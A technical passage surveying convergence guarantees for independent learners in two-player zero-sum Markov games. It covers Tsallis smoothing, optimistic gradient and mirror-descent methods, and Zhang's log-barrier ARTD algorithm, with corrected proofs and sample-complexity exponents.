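The same temperature gives different amounts of smoothing with Tsallis entropy and softmax, however. The bonus $4\tau\sum\sqrt{w_a}$ ranges from $4\tau$ to $4\tau\sqrt A$, so smoothing lowers a player's payoff by at most $4\tau(\sqrt A-1)$. With two actions that is $1.66\,\tau$, against $0.69\,\tau$ for softmax. In the earlier example of a matrix game with payoffs between −1 and 1 and a target Nash gap of 0.1, the Tsallis learner needs a temperature of 0.030 and the softmax learner 0.072. At these temperatures, if the estimates for the two actions are −1 and 1, the Tsallis learner still tries the worse action about once in 1,200 rounds, and the softmax learner about once in a trillion.

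The square comes from the choice $\alpha=1/2$. In general the probability falls like $\tau^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, so smaller values of $\alpha$ would explore more.

### The assumption and the floor

The learning rule is otherwise the same as in the 2023 preprint by Chen and colleagues, including the reset of policies and estimates at the start of every outer round. The assumption is also essentially the same, namely that some benchmark pair, which the players need not know, induces an irreducible chain with a finite mixing time.

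Ouhamma and Kamgarpour motivate the assumption with a three-state example. In state 0, a single agent picks $a$, which leads to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, or $b$, which leads to state 0 or 1 with equal probability. From states 1 and 2, play goes to state 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent that picks $a$ with probability $\xi$ spends a share $\xi/(4+2\xi)$ of its time in state 2. This share tends to zero as $\xi$ does, so the hitting time has no uniform bound. In a two-player version, the second player can make state 2 unreachable.

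They also wrongly say that the example's mixing time goes to infinity as $\xi$ approaches 1. After the first step, the chain's distance from its stationary distribution at least halves at every step, and the chain mixes to accuracy 1/4 within two steps for every $\xi$. The proof is in an earlier version of the paper, *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2023), and it drops a factor of 1/4 under a square root. The general point still holds, because mixing times do grow without limit in the two-state example of Chen and colleagues.

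The lemma on exploration states that every policy in the algorithm gives every action at least

$$\ell=\Big(\sqrt A+\frac{1}{2\tau(1-\gamma)}\Big)^{-2}.$$

The proof bounds the distance $x-q(a)$. Here $x$ is at most $2\tau\sqrt A$ above the highest estimate, and the estimates stay between $\pm1/(1-\gamma)$. Two estimates can differ by $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is twice the gap used in the formula, so the 2 in the formula's denominator should be removed. This lowers the floor by a factor of at most 4 and does not change any exponent. As with softmax, averaging the policies preserves the floor throughout a round.

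The floor is of order $\tau^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and two actions, the constants in the proof require $\tau\approx5\times10^{-6}$ to guarantee a bias of at most 0.1. The corrected floor is then about $3\times10^{-13}$, compared with around $10^{-149{,}000}$ for softmax.

Every policy pair thus has margins $\delta_1=\delta_2=\ell$. By the lemma on margins and mixing times, the slowest chain mixes in $O(\ell^{-2r_b})=O(\tau^{-4r_b})$ steps, where $r_b$ is the number of steps in which the benchmark chain can go from any state to any other.

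### Smoothness and strong convexity

The proof again tracks the regularised Nash gap of each local game, now with $H(w)=4\sum\sqrt{w_a}$ in place of Shannon entropy. The key lemma says how this gap $V$ varies with one player's policy while the other's stays fixed:

- $V$ is $\tau$-strongly convex, so it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola with second derivative $\tau$.
- On the set of policies whose probabilities are all at least $\delta$, it is smooth with constant
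$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,A\,\sigma^2}{\tau}+\frac{\tau}{\delta^{3/2}},$$
where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the opponent's payoff matrix.

Both parts follow largely from the second derivative of $-4\sqrt w$, which is $w^{-3/2}$. This is at least 1 for any probability and at most $\delta^{-3/2}$ for probabilities above the floor. By strong convexity, a player with a small gap is close to its smoothed best response, with a squared distance of at most $2V/\tau$. Smoothness limits how far a discrete policy step can overshoot. With $\delta$ of order $\tau^2$, the second term of the constant is of order $\tau^{-2}$, whereas the softmax proof had a factor that grew exponentially.

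The proof also needs small errors in the estimates to cause only small changes in the smoothed response. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour show that an error of size $e$ changes the policy by at most $2\sqrt2\,A\,e/\tau$. Differentiating the formula for $w_a$ gives the tighter bound $e/\tau$, the same as for softmax.

Given these properties, a small step by both players towards their smoothed best responses lowers $V$ at a rate of at least $\tfrac78V$, up to a term that measures how far the local game is from zero-sum. The rest of the argument tracks the same four coupled errors as the 2023 proof.

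### The theorem and the exponent 80

The step sizes are $\alpha_k=\alpha/(k+h)$ for the estimates and $\beta_k=\beta/(k+h)$ for the policies. Let $z$ be the bound on the mixing time at accuracy $\beta_K$ and $k_0$ the first step by which a full mixing time has passed. After $T$ outer rounds of $K\ge k_0$ steps, the expected Nash gap of the final policies is at most

$$\frac{c_1SAT}{\tau(1-\gamma)^3}\Big(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\Big)^{T-1}+\frac{c_2SA\,z^2\alpha^{3/2}}{\sqrt{\alpha_{k_0}}\;\beta\,(1-\gamma)^4}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt K}+\frac{c_3\sqrt A\;\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

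with numerical constants $c_1,c_2,c_3$. The terms are the errors of value iteration, of learning within a round and of smoothing.

Ouhamma and Kamgarpour take $z$ to be of order $\tau^{-12}\log K$ and require a ratio $\beta/\alpha$ of order $\tau^{15}$. The middle term then grows like $\tau^{-24}\cdot\tau^{-15}/\sqrt K$. Balancing it against the bias $\tau$ gives $\sqrt K=\tau^{-40}$. Hence they set $\tau=K^{-1/80}$ and obtain

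$$K=\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-80}),\qquad T=\tilde O(\log(1/\varepsilon)),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

This count leaves out a factor of $\sqrt\alpha$. The theorem requires $\beta>4$, so $\alpha$ has to grow like $\tau^{-15}$. The expression from the softmax analysis, $z^4/(c^3\varepsilon^2)$ with $c=\beta/\alpha$, includes the factor and gives an exponent of $48+45+2=95$.

With either exponent, the temperature falls very slowly. A round of a trillion steps would use $\tau=10^{-12/80}\approx0.71$. At that temperature, a player whose estimates are −1 and 1 still picks the worse action 16% of the time. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by $2^{80}$, about $10^{24}$.

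The same rate holds for learning a best response to a fixed opponent if some policy of the learner forms a well-behaved pair with the opponent's policy.

### Why the exponent must depend on the game

The number $r_b$ does not appear in the exponent 80, although the mixing bound contains $(\delta_1\delta_2)^{r_b}$. The AAAI paper avoids it through two claims. One is that $z$ grows no faster than $\tau^{-12}$ in any game. The other is a lemma that for every pair in the soft policy class,

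$$\mu_\pi(s)\ge\delta_1\delta_2\,\mu_{b,\min}.$$

The four-state corridor is a counterexample to the lemma. Uniform play is a valid benchmark, with $\mu_{b,\min}=1/85$. For margins of 0.1, the lemma guarantees that the last state is visited at least once every 8,500 steps on average, but players who choose "go" 10% of the time are there only once every 1,010,101 steps. The lemma fails because reaching the last state takes three joint moves in a row, while its bound includes the exploration margins for only one.

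The appendix of the earlier version shows the error in the proof of a similar bound. The proof uses the fact that $k$ more steps leave the stationary distribution unchanged, replaces the $k$-step transitions under $\pi$ with those of the benchmark, and lets $k$ go to infinity. It includes only a single factor $\ell$ for the replacement, but the correct factor is $(\delta_1\delta_2)^k$, which vanishes in that limit. Stopping at $k=r_b$ gives a valid bound with the factor $(\delta_1\delta_2)^{r_b}$.

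The claim about mixing fails in a similar way. The two joined corridors have a mixing time of order $(\delta_1\delta_2)^{-3}$, which is exactly of order $\tau^{-12}$ when each margin is of order $\tau^2$. If crossing over took four joint moves instead of three, the mixing time would grow like $\tau^{-16}$.

Repairing both steps keeps the result polynomial for any fixed game. The mixing time is then of order $\tau^{-4r_b}$. The ratio $c$ has to be of order $\mu_{\min}\ell^4\tau^3$, which can be as small as $\tau^{4r_b+11}$. Inserting these into $z^4/(c^3\varepsilon^2)$ gives

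$$K\sim\varepsilon^{-(28r_b+35)},$$

up to logarithms and factors that do not depend on $\varepsilon$. Since $r_b$ can be as large as $(S-1)^2+1$ in a game with $S$ states, the exponent can be enormous.

### What changed between versions

The first preprint, from December 2023, was subtitled "A Single Time-scale Algorithm Under Weak Reachability", and Ouhamma and Kamgarpour presented the work at an ICML workshop in 2024. Their May 2024 revision gave the sample complexity as $\varepsilon^{-(24r_b+28)}$, so the exponent did depend on the game. The exponent was still too small because its derivation used the faulty bound on state visits and omitted $\sqrt\alpha$.

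The AAAI version, published in March 2026, has a new subtitle, "Relaxing Strong Reachability and Mixing Time Assumptions", and a single exponent, 80. The older formula gives 52 for $r_b=1$ and 100 for $r_b=3$, so the new rate is worse for some games and better for others. A later revision of the full paper, in notation close to the AAAI version's, still contains the mixing bound with the exponent $r_b$.

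Dropping "single time-scale" from the title was sensible. The ratio of the two step sizes stays constant during a run, but it must shrink like $\tau^{15}$ as the target accuracy gets tighter. At $\tau=0.1$ the policies would move about $10^{15}$ times more slowly than the estimates, ignoring constants. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour acknowledge that such small steps can be limiting in practice.

Ouhamma and Kamgarpour also call their result the first polynomial sample complexity without strong reachability or uniform mixing. That is plausible for their 2023 preprint. But in September 2024, before the AAAI version, Chen and colleagues obtained a polynomial bound from uniform exploration under the same single-pair assumption. In the AAAI version, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour compare their result only with Chen and colleagues' 2023 preprint.

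### The price in samples

The formula above uses the general bounds on mixing and visits. For a particular game, one can instead insert its worst mixing time and smallest state share, as in the calculation for uniform exploration.

| Game | Uniform exploration | Tsallis smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Coin game variant | $\varepsilon^{-12}$ | $\varepsilon^{-49}$ |
| Two states that change by agreement | $\varepsilon^{-16}$ | $\varepsilon^{-63}$ |
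| Four-state corridor | $\varepsilon^{-22}$ | $\varepsilon^{-79}$ |

Each extra state in the corridor adds 12 to the exponent for Tsallis smoothing and 4 for uniform exploration. With six states, the Tsallis exponent exceeds 95. As before, these exponents are worst cases over all policies that the margin allows.

The weaker assumption accounts for only part of the worse bound. Even if the mixing time and the smallest state share did not depend on the margin, the Tsallis bound would be $\varepsilon^{-35}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-8}$ for uniform exploration. Part of this difference arises because the margin is of order $\tau^2$ instead of $\tau$, but most of it comes from the 2023 method of separating the coupled errors, which Chen and colleagues replaced in 2024. If their newer argument also worked for Tsallis entropy, the same balance of errors would suggest a bound of roughly $\varepsilon^{-10}$.

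Ouhamma and Kamgarpour list exponents between 5.5 and a little over 9 for methods that assume all policies reach all states. Some of these exponents are for weaker kinds of convergence or for players who share information.

The weaker assumption also makes the method hard to tune. The step sizes depend on the benchmark's smallest state share and on its spectral gap, which measures how fast the benchmark chain mixes. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour suggest estimating both with standard techniques for simulating Markov chains. But a player can observe the benchmark chain only if the opponent plays its half of the benchmark pair, and independent learners cannot arrange that.

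## Games in which every policy reaches every state (Wei and co-authors, 2021; Cai and co-authors, 2023)

The exponents for uniform exploration and Tsallis smoothing depend on the game when rarely trying an action also makes some states rarely visited. This cannot happen if every pair of policies reaches every state. Wei and colleagues make this assumption, as do Cai, Luo, Wei and Zheng in the main result of *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. Their bounds have the same exponent in every such game.

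### What a uniform hitting time gives

With a uniform hitting time $L$, play takes at most $L$ steps on average to reach any state from any other, even if both players' policies are deterministic.

The bound also holds when learners change their policies during play. If one person picked both players' actions to delay the arrival at a target state for as long as possible, a fixed choice of action in each state would achieve the longest expected delay. Such a choice is a pair of deterministic stationary policies, so the expected delay is at most $L$ steps, and changing policies cannot increase it beyond that. By Markov's inequality, play reaches the target within $2L$ steps with probability at least 1/2 from any start. With $L=100$, 2,000 steps make ten such periods, so the chance of missing the state in all of them is below one in a thousand.

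When every policy reaches every state, players need the exploration margin only to ensure that they try every action. If a player takes every action with probability at least $\delta$, its average wait to take a given action in a given state is at most $(L+1)/\delta$ steps. Dividing the margin by 10 therefore multiplies this bound by 10. In the four-state corridor, where play advances only if both players choose "go", the same change makes the wait for an action in the last state about ten million times as long.

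The corridor violates the assumption because players who always choose "stop" never leave the first state. The corridor with random moves, in which play always advances with probability at least 0.05, satisfies it with $L=8{,}420$. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption avoids the difficulty of exploring the state space.

### Optimistic gradient steps

If both players in the coin-matching game take plain gradient steps of size $\eta=0.1$, each round takes them about 0.5% further from the equilibrium, until one of them plays a pure strategy. Optimistic gradient descent/ascent repairs this by using each gradient twice. Player 1 keeps a base policy $\hat x$ and plays a second policy $x$. If $g_t$ lists the payoffs of its actions against the opponent's current policy and $\Pi$ projects onto the set of valid policies, the update is

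$$\hat x_{t+1}=\Pi(\hat x_t+\eta g_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi(\hat x_{t+1}+\eta g_t).$$

The second step uses the latest gradient as a prediction of the next one. With this step, the players in the coin-matching game with $\eta=0.1$ get about 0.5% closer to equilibrium each round.

In a Markov game, the players could run this update in each state on the local game defined by their current policies. But that local game would change whenever the policies in later states changed, which would make learning unstable. Wei and colleagues instead let a critic, a separate value estimate for each state, follow the policies slowly:

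$$v_t(s)=(1-\beta_t)\,v_{t-1}(s)+\beta_t\,\rho_t(s),\qquad \beta_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},\quad H=\frac{2}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\rho_t(s)$ estimates the value of the current local game under the current policies. With $\gamma=0.9$, the critic's step size is 0.175 at the hundredth update and 0.02 at the thousandth.

The proof tracks the squared distance from the base policies to the set of equilibria. In a matrix game, each update adds one term to this distance and subtracts another, both proportional to how much the played policies have just moved. With a small step size, the subtracted term is larger. A Markov game adds two errors, one from the change in the local game since the last update and one from the local game's distance to the equilibrium local game. Because the critic averages past play, Wei and colleagues can bound most of both errors by weighted sums of past policy movements, which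 the subtracted terms offset over time. The remaining error goes to zero as the critic's updates slow down.

Suppose every gradient and value estimate has error at most $e$. After $T$ updates, the Nash gap of the base policies, averaged over the updates, is at most of order

$$\frac{S}{\eta(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}}+\frac{S\sqrt e}{\sqrt\eta\,(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound takes the worst starting state at each update. For the last base policies, the squared distance to equilibrium, averaged over states, is at most of order

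$$\frac{S^2}{\eta^4C^4(1-\gamma)^4\,T}+\frac{e}{\eta\,C^2(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the game and measures how steeply the local gaps rise as the policies move away from equilibrium. It is always positive but can be tiny. If a player has one good action and one that is worse by 0.01, $C$ is about 0.007, and the factor $C^{-4}$ is about 400 million. Before the players add exploration, the played policies differ from the base policies by at most one gradient step.

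### Sampling in joint phases

With payoff-based feedback, the players must estimate the gradients. Wei and colleagues have both players hold their policies fixed for a phase of $n$ steps and mix in uniform play so that every action has probability at least $(1-\gamma)e/(2A)$. For each state and action, each player then averages $r+\gamma v(s')$ over the steps on which it took that action in that state.

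Reaching the required accuracy takes on the order of $A^2/e^2$ samples of each state-action pair, and each sample takes up to about $AL/((1-\gamma)e)$ steps. Ignoring logarithms, this gives

$$n\sim\frac{A^3L}{(1-\gamma)\,e^3}.$$

Two of the three powers of $1/e$ come from the noise, and the third comes from the margin. Bringing the average Nash gap to $\varepsilon$ requires $e$ of order $\varepsilon^2$ and about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates, so the total is $\varepsilon^{-8}$ steps. Two of these eight powers come from the margin. The last-iterate bound also gives $\varepsilon^{-8}$, because the Nash gap is at most proportional to the distance from equilibrium.

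Each player estimates values using only the observed states and payoffs, which are the same for both players except that the payoffs have opposite signs. If the players' initial value estimates sum to zero, their later estimates do too, so the local games stay zero-sum. In the algorithms of Sayin and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, players compute values from private estimates, so the proofs need extra steps to handle a mismatch between the two players' values.

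However, both players' phases must start and end at the same time. If player 1 changes its policy in the middle of player 2's phase, player 2's averages mix payoffs against two different policies. The players also need a bound on $L$ in advance to choose $n$. Chen and colleagues therefore do not count the method as completely independent.

The method is rational in the weaker sense that it learns a best response to an opponent who plays one stationary policy throughout. The same $L$ applies, because the assumption covers every pair formed by the learner's policy and the opponent's.

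### Mirror descent with entropy

Cai and colleagues remove the joint phases. Their players update after every step, without knowing $L$. In a matrix game, a player turns its payoffs into losses between 0 and 1. After taking action $a_t$ with probability $x_t(a_t)$ and suffering loss $\ell_t$, it forms the estimates

$$\hat\ell_t(a)=\frac{\mathbf 1\{a=a_t\}\,\ell_t}{x_t(a)+b_t},$$

and then updates its policy by

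$$x_{t+1}=\arg\min_{x\in\Omega_{t+1}}\Big\{\sum_a x(a)\big(\hat\ell_t(a)+\tau_t\log x_t(a)\big)+\frac{1}{\eta_t}\mathrm{KL}(x,x_t)\Big\}.$$

This is a step of mirror descent, a gradient method that here measures distance between policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of the Euclidean distance. The set $\Omega_t$ contains the policies that give every action a probability of at least $1/(At^2)$.

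If the player ignores $\Omega_{t+1}$, the update has the closed form

$$x_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ x_t(a)^{1-\eta_t\tau_t}\,e^{-\eta_t\hat\ell_t(a)} .$$

The entropy bonus makes the exponent slightly less than 1, which pulls the policy towards uniform play. If the losses and the temperature $\tau$ stayed fixed, the policy would converge to the softmax response with temperature $\tau$. When two such learners play each other, the pull towards uniform play also damps the cycling that occurs under plain mirror descent.

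### What the shrinking margin does

The set $\Omega_t$ imposes a margin of $1/(At^2)$, which keeps $|\log x_t(a)|$ from becoming very large, so the margin enters the bounds only through logarithms. It is far too small to provide the exploration. With two actions, a player that always gave one of them the minimum probability would play it less than once on average in an infinite run.

Exploration comes from the update itself. The action the player took usually gets a positive loss estimate and the others get zero, so the others gain weight. The offset $b_t$ strengthens this effect by understating the losses of rare actions. After a million rounds $b_t$ is about 0.0056, and the loss estimate for an action with probability 0.001 is on average only 15% of its true loss.

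The noise from rare actions also does less damage than it did to the best-response learners. An action with probability $x$ produces an estimate of up to $1/(x+b_t)$, but mirror descent with KL moves small probabilities only in proportion to their size. The harm from noise is proportional to the squared estimate weighted by $x$, which averages at most

$$x\cdot x\cdot\frac{1}{(x+b_t)^2}\le 1 .$$

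The sum over actions is at most $A$, no matter how small the probabilities are. The bounds of Chen and colleagues, however, depend directly on how rarely the least likely action is sampled.

For the analysis, Cai and colleagues add the entropy bonuses to the game and track the KL divergence from its equilibrium to the current policies. Each update shrinks this divergence by a factor of $1-\eta_t\tau_t$. They choose $\tau_t=t^{-1/8}$, $b_t=t^{-3/8}$ and $\eta_t=t^{-5/8}$. The offset, the sampling noise and the movement of the equilibrium as the temperature falls then each leave an error of order $t^{-1/4}$. The Nash gap is at most of the order of the square root of the divergence plus the temperature, so it falls like

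$$\sqrt A\;t^{-1/8},$$

up to logarithms. With high probability this holds for the current policies in all rounds at once. For the expected gap, the rate improves to $t^{-1/6}$. Halving the gap therefore takes 256 times as many rounds in the first case and 64 times as many in the second.

### Slow values in a Markov game

In a Markov game, each player runs this update separately in every state and counts the visits $c$ to that state. It uses $r_t+\gamma v_t(s_{t+1})$ in place of the payoff, converted to a loss, and updates its value estimate by

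$$v_{t+1}(s_t)=(1-\beta_c)\,v_t(s_t)+\beta_c\big(r_t+\gamma v_t(s_{t+1})\big).$$

As in the method of Wei and colleagues, both players can compute this from what they observe, so their estimates sum to zero if they start from matching values and use the same step sizes. The estimates leave out the entropy bonuses. Earlier regularised methods for Markov games included both players' entropies in the values, so the players had to tell each other how random their policies were. Leaving out the bonuses creates a mismatch between the policy and value updates, but it vanishes as the temperature falls.

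The schedules depend on a number $\nu>0$, which can be as small as one likes:

| Quantity | Matrix game, round $t$ | Markov game, $c$-th visit to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | $t^{-1/8}$ | $c^{-1/(9+\nu)}/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Offset in the loss estimate | $t^{-3/8}$ | $c^{-3/(9+\nu)}$ |
| Policy step | $t^{-5/8}$ | $(1-\gamma)\,c^{-5/(9+\nu)}$ |
| Value step | none | $c^{-9/(9+\nu)}$ |
| Margin | $1/(At^2)$ | $1/(Ac^2)$ |

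The hitting time matters because other states' values keep changing between two visits to a state. By the assumption, these visits are at most about $L$ steps apart, up to logarithmic factors, which limits the number of changes. Every state has also had at least about $t/L$ visits by step $t$, so each change is small. The local game therefore changes slowly enough for the policies to track it.

The rate is worse than in a matrix game because the values have to move more slowly than the policies. A value step of size $\beta_c$ shifts the regularised equilibrium by up to about $\beta_c/\tau_c$, and the policies approach the new equilibrium at rate $\eta_c\tau_c$, so the remaining error is of order $\beta_c/(\eta_c\tau_c^2)$. To keep this error as small as the others, the value step must shrink like the ninth power of the temperature. It must also shrink a little more slowly than $1/c$, because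 with steps of exactly $1/c$, discounting alone would reduce an old error only like $c^{-(1-\gamma)}$. This makes $\nu$ positive.

With high probability, the Nash gap of the current policies at every step $t$ is at most of order

$$\frac{A\,L^{2+1/\nu}}{(1-\gamma)^{2+1/\nu}}\;t^{-1/(9+\nu)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, some of them with powers that also grow like $1/\nu$. Zhang has since improved the rate to $t^{-1/4}$ under the same assumption.

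A smaller $\nu$ improves the rate but increases the factor in front. Even with the best $\nu$, the number of steps in the bound of Cai and colleagues grows like $L^{27}$, whereas the bound of Wei and colleagues grows linearly in $L$. In the corridor with random moves, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a target gap of 0.1, the formula of Cai and colleagues gives about $10^{150}$ steps, and that of Wei and colleagues gives about $10^{69}$ for the average gap. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, and neither is a prediction of how long learning takes. But removing the coordination made the proven bound much worse in games with long hitting times.

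### Games without any reachability assumption

Cai and colleagues also study games in which the players may never see some states, such as the original corridor. No learner can be sure to find an equilibrium policy for every state in these games, because some states may be extremely unlikely under all policies. Cai and colleagues add a bonus to the value updates so that each player overestimates the value of states with few visits, and the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. The two players' values no longer sum to zero, because each player is optimistic about its own value. But whenever play passes through states where the two values disagree strongly, the new data reduces the disagreement, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

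They prove a new kind of guarantee for this method, called path convergence. Let $Q_*^s$ be the payoff matrix of the local game at state $s$ when both players follow an equilibrium from the next step on. Path convergence means that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{x}x^\top Q_*^{s_t}\,y_t^{s_t}-\min_{y}(x_t^{s_t})^\top Q_*^{s_t}\,y\Big)\longrightarrow 0,$$

where $x_t^{s_t}$ and $y_t^{s_t}$ are the players' current policies at the visited state $s_t$. Each term is the Nash gap of one local game, so it counts only what a player could gain by changing its action now, if both played optimally afterwards.

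This is weaker than last-iterate convergence because it covers only the states that play visits and bounds only an average over time. It also does not account for deviations that exploit an opponent's later mistakes. Suppose a game has two states, Lobby and Arena. In Lobby, player 1 receives 0.4 per step, and player 2 decides whether to stay or to move to Arena for good. In Arena, the players match coins forever, and player 1 receives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With optimal play in Arena, player 2 would lose 0.5 per step, so it stays in Lobby.

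Now suppose player 1's policy for Arena is to always show heads. Play never leaves Lobby, and every term in the sum is zero. But player 2 could move to Arena and always show tails, and after that it would lose nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, its total loss would fall from 4 to 0.4, so the Nash gap from Lobby is 3.6. Path convergence therefore does not even imply that the average Nash gap at the visited states goes to zero.

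Wei and colleagues prove that the Nash gap is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest of these local gaps, so the bound is small only when the local gaps are small in all states at once. In the example, player 1's policy has a large local gap in Arena.

The theorem bounds the number of steps at which the local gap exceeds a threshold $u$. Up to logarithms, it is at most of order

$$\frac{S^2A^3}{u^9(1-\gamma)^{16}},$$

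with no dependence on a hitting time. The average local gap after $T$ steps is therefore at most about $u$ plus a multiple of $u^{-9}/T$. Choosing $u=T^{-1/10}$ balances the two terms and gives a rate of $t^{-1/10}$. The bound also contains the 20th power of a logarithm, which in a game as small as the corridor is already around $10^{24}$ after a million steps.

Path convergence still gives a guarantee about the players' payoffs. Suppose that after each step the game restarts with probability $1-\gamma$ from a fixed distribution over states. Cai and colleagues show that each player's average payoff per step then approaches $1-\gamma$ times its equilibrium value, so neither does worse than it would at equilibrium. In the example, player 1 receives 0.4 per step, the same as at equilibrium, even though its policy for Arena is bad.

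Cai and colleagues also propose a definition of last-iterate convergence for games that restart in this way, based on the Nash gap averaged over the starting states. In 2023 they knew of no method that achieved this convergence without further assumptions on the transitions, even for a single player.

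## A faster rate and the known lower bound (Zhang, October 2026)

The method of Cai and colleagues needs no joint phases, but its bound on the Nash gap falls only like $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$. In October 2026, Zhang improved the rate to $t^{-1/4}$ with the same feedback and assumption of a uniform hitting time $L$. A lower bound for matrix games suggests that payoff-based learners cannot achieve a faster rate in general.

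### Two value estimates instead of one

In the method of Cai and colleagues, the value estimates average out the noise in the payoffs and also define the local games in which the players learn their policies. These two roles conflict, because averaging requires steps large enough to keep up with the current policies, and such steps change the local games too much for policy learning. Zhang's algorithm, Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD), keeps two estimates per state, a fast one $z(s)$ and a slow one $w(s)$. TD stands for temporal difference, the gap between a value estimate and the payoff plus next value that a player then observes.

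Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and both estimates refer to $1-\gamma$ times the value, so they lie between 0 and 1 too. When play moves from $s$ to $s'$ with payoff $r$, both players compute

$$Y=(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,w(s'),\qquad z(s)\leftarrow(1-\kappa)\,z(s)+\kappa\,Y .$$

Player 2 can work out $r$ from its own payoff $-r$. As in the methods of Wei and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues, the players' values match throughout, so the local games stay exactly zero-sum.

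The slow estimate $w$ changes only at the end of a cover, a stretch of play that lasts until every state has supplied at least one transition. In the coin game, every cover takes two steps. In the two-state chain that spends 999 of every 1,000 steps in state A, updating $w$ after every step could change the local game at B about a thousand times between visits to B. With covers, that game changes at most once between visits. Both players see the states, so their covers end together, and nobody has to choose a phase length in advance.

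At the end of a cover, the players clip each difference $z(s) - w(s)$ to $[-\tau, \tau]$ and add $\beta$ times the result to $w(s)$. No value therefore moves by more than $\beta\tau$ in one update, however wrong it is.

### The log-barrier update

To update its policy, a player turns $Y$ into a loss $\ell$ between −1 and 1. It subtracts $w(s)$, reverses the sign if it is player 1, and divides by

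$$q=1-\gamma+\gamma\big(\max_s w(s)-\min_s w(s)\big)+\tau .$$

Its loss estimate $\hat g$ is $\ell/p_i$ for the action $i$ it just played with probability $p_i$, and zero for the others. With $\theta=\tau/q$, the new policy at that state is

$$p^+=\arg\min_{u_i\ge h}\Big\{\alpha\langle\hat g,u\rangle+\alpha\theta\,\Psi(u)+D_\Psi(u,p)\Big\},\qquad \Psi(u)=-\sum_i\log u_i .$$

The function $\Psi$ is the log-barrier, which goes to infinity as any probability approaches zero. The divergence $D_\Psi(u,p)=\sum_i\big(u_i/p_i-1-\log(u_i/p_i)\big)$ measures how far the policy moves relative to its current probabilities.

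The player updates the reciprocals $1/p_i$ of its action probabilities. It multiplies the reciprocal for the action it played by $1+\alpha\ell$ and divides all the reciprocals by $1+\alpha\theta$. It then adds the same number to each reciprocal, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1 after any below $h$ are raised to $h$.

Suppose $\alpha=0.01$, and a player draws an action that has probability 0.001 and receives the lowest possible loss, $\ell=-1$. The reciprocal of the action's probability falls from 1,000 to 990, so the probability rises to about 0.00101. With the same loss estimate, mirror descent with the KL divergence would multiply the action's weight by $e^{10}$ and raise its probability to 0.96. Cai and colleagues avoid such jumps by adding an offset that biases the estimates.

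Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) had already used this property for matrix games in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. The relevant measure of noise is bounded in every round with the log-barrier, but only on average with Shannon entropy. They say this difference is why their guarantees hold with high probability and not just in expectation.

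The barrier also provides most of the exploration. Against a fixed opponent, the policy settles at $p_i=\tau/(F_i-b)$, where $F_i$ is the expected loss of action $i$ before the division by $q$ and $b$ is the same for all actions. An action worse than the best by $\Delta$, with $\Delta$ well above $\tau$, gets a probability of about $\tau/\Delta$. For two actions with estimates 1 and 0 and $\tau=0.01$, the worse one has probability 0.0099, compared with 0.00038 under Tsallis smoothing and $4\times10^{-44}$ under softmax. With $d$ actions, the smoothing raises the expected loss by at most $d\tau$. In the proof, the probabilities in the reference policies that the learners track stay well above the floor $h$, so the floor mainly limits the harm if the learners move away from those policies.

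### How the step sizes follow from the temperature

Let $A$ and $B$ be the players' numbers of actions, $c$ a small constant, and $\varepsilon_\tau=\min\{1,(A+B)\theta\}$ the relative accuracy that the current temperature allows. Each step size keeps one source of error on the order of $\tau$.

| Quantity | Choice | Order in $\tau$ | Error that it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor $h$ | $c\,\varepsilon_\tau/(A+B)$ | $\tau$ | Loss from forced exploration |
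| Averaging step $\kappa$ | $c\,\varepsilon_\tau^2$ | $\tau^2$ | Noise in $z$, about $q\sqrt\kappa$ |
| Policy step $\alpha$ | $c\,\theta\kappa$ | $\tau^3$ | Lag of $z$ behind the policies, about $\alpha q/\kappa=c\tau$ |
| Value step $\beta$ | $c\,\theta\alpha$ | $\tau^4$ | Lag of the policies behind the local games, about $\beta\tau/(\alpha\theta)=c\tau$ |

At the end of each cover, the players also lower the temperature to

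$$\tau^+=\tau\left(1-\frac{\beta}{2\big(\frac1{1-\gamma}+\sqrt{A+B}\big)}\cdot\frac{\tau}{\max\{\tau,\ \max_s|z(s)-w(s)|\}}\right).$$

If the largest difference between $z$ and $w$ is ten times $\tau$, the temperature falls a tenth as fast. The values need this extra time because their targets also move. A value far from its target moves by $\beta\tau$ per cover, and the target can move away by up to $\gamma\beta\tau$, so the error is guaranteed to shrink by only $(1-\gamma)\beta\tau$.

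Since $\beta$ is of order $\tau^4$, each cover raises $\tau^{-4}$ by roughly a constant. So after $n$ covers the temperature $\tau$ is of order $n^{-1/4}$, and the Nash gap is proportional to it.

### The theorem

If both players run ARTD with a small enough $c$, then for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policies in play satisfy

$$\text{Nash gap at step }t\ \le\ \tilde O\!\left((A+B)\Big[\frac{L+1}{(1-\gamma)^{9}\,(t+1)}\Big]^{1/4}\right)$$

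at all steps at once. The players do not need to know $L$, the length of the run or $\delta$. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many steps.

Cai and colleagues compare the policies with the equilibrium of the regularised local game, which can shift by up to $1/\tau$ times the change in the values, and this slowed their method. Zhang's proof instead compares them with an imaginary policy pair that takes one gradient step with exact payoffs at each visit. The step size directly limits how far this pair moves. The sampled policies stay close to it, and the pair's gap in the local game is at most $2(A+B)\tau$.

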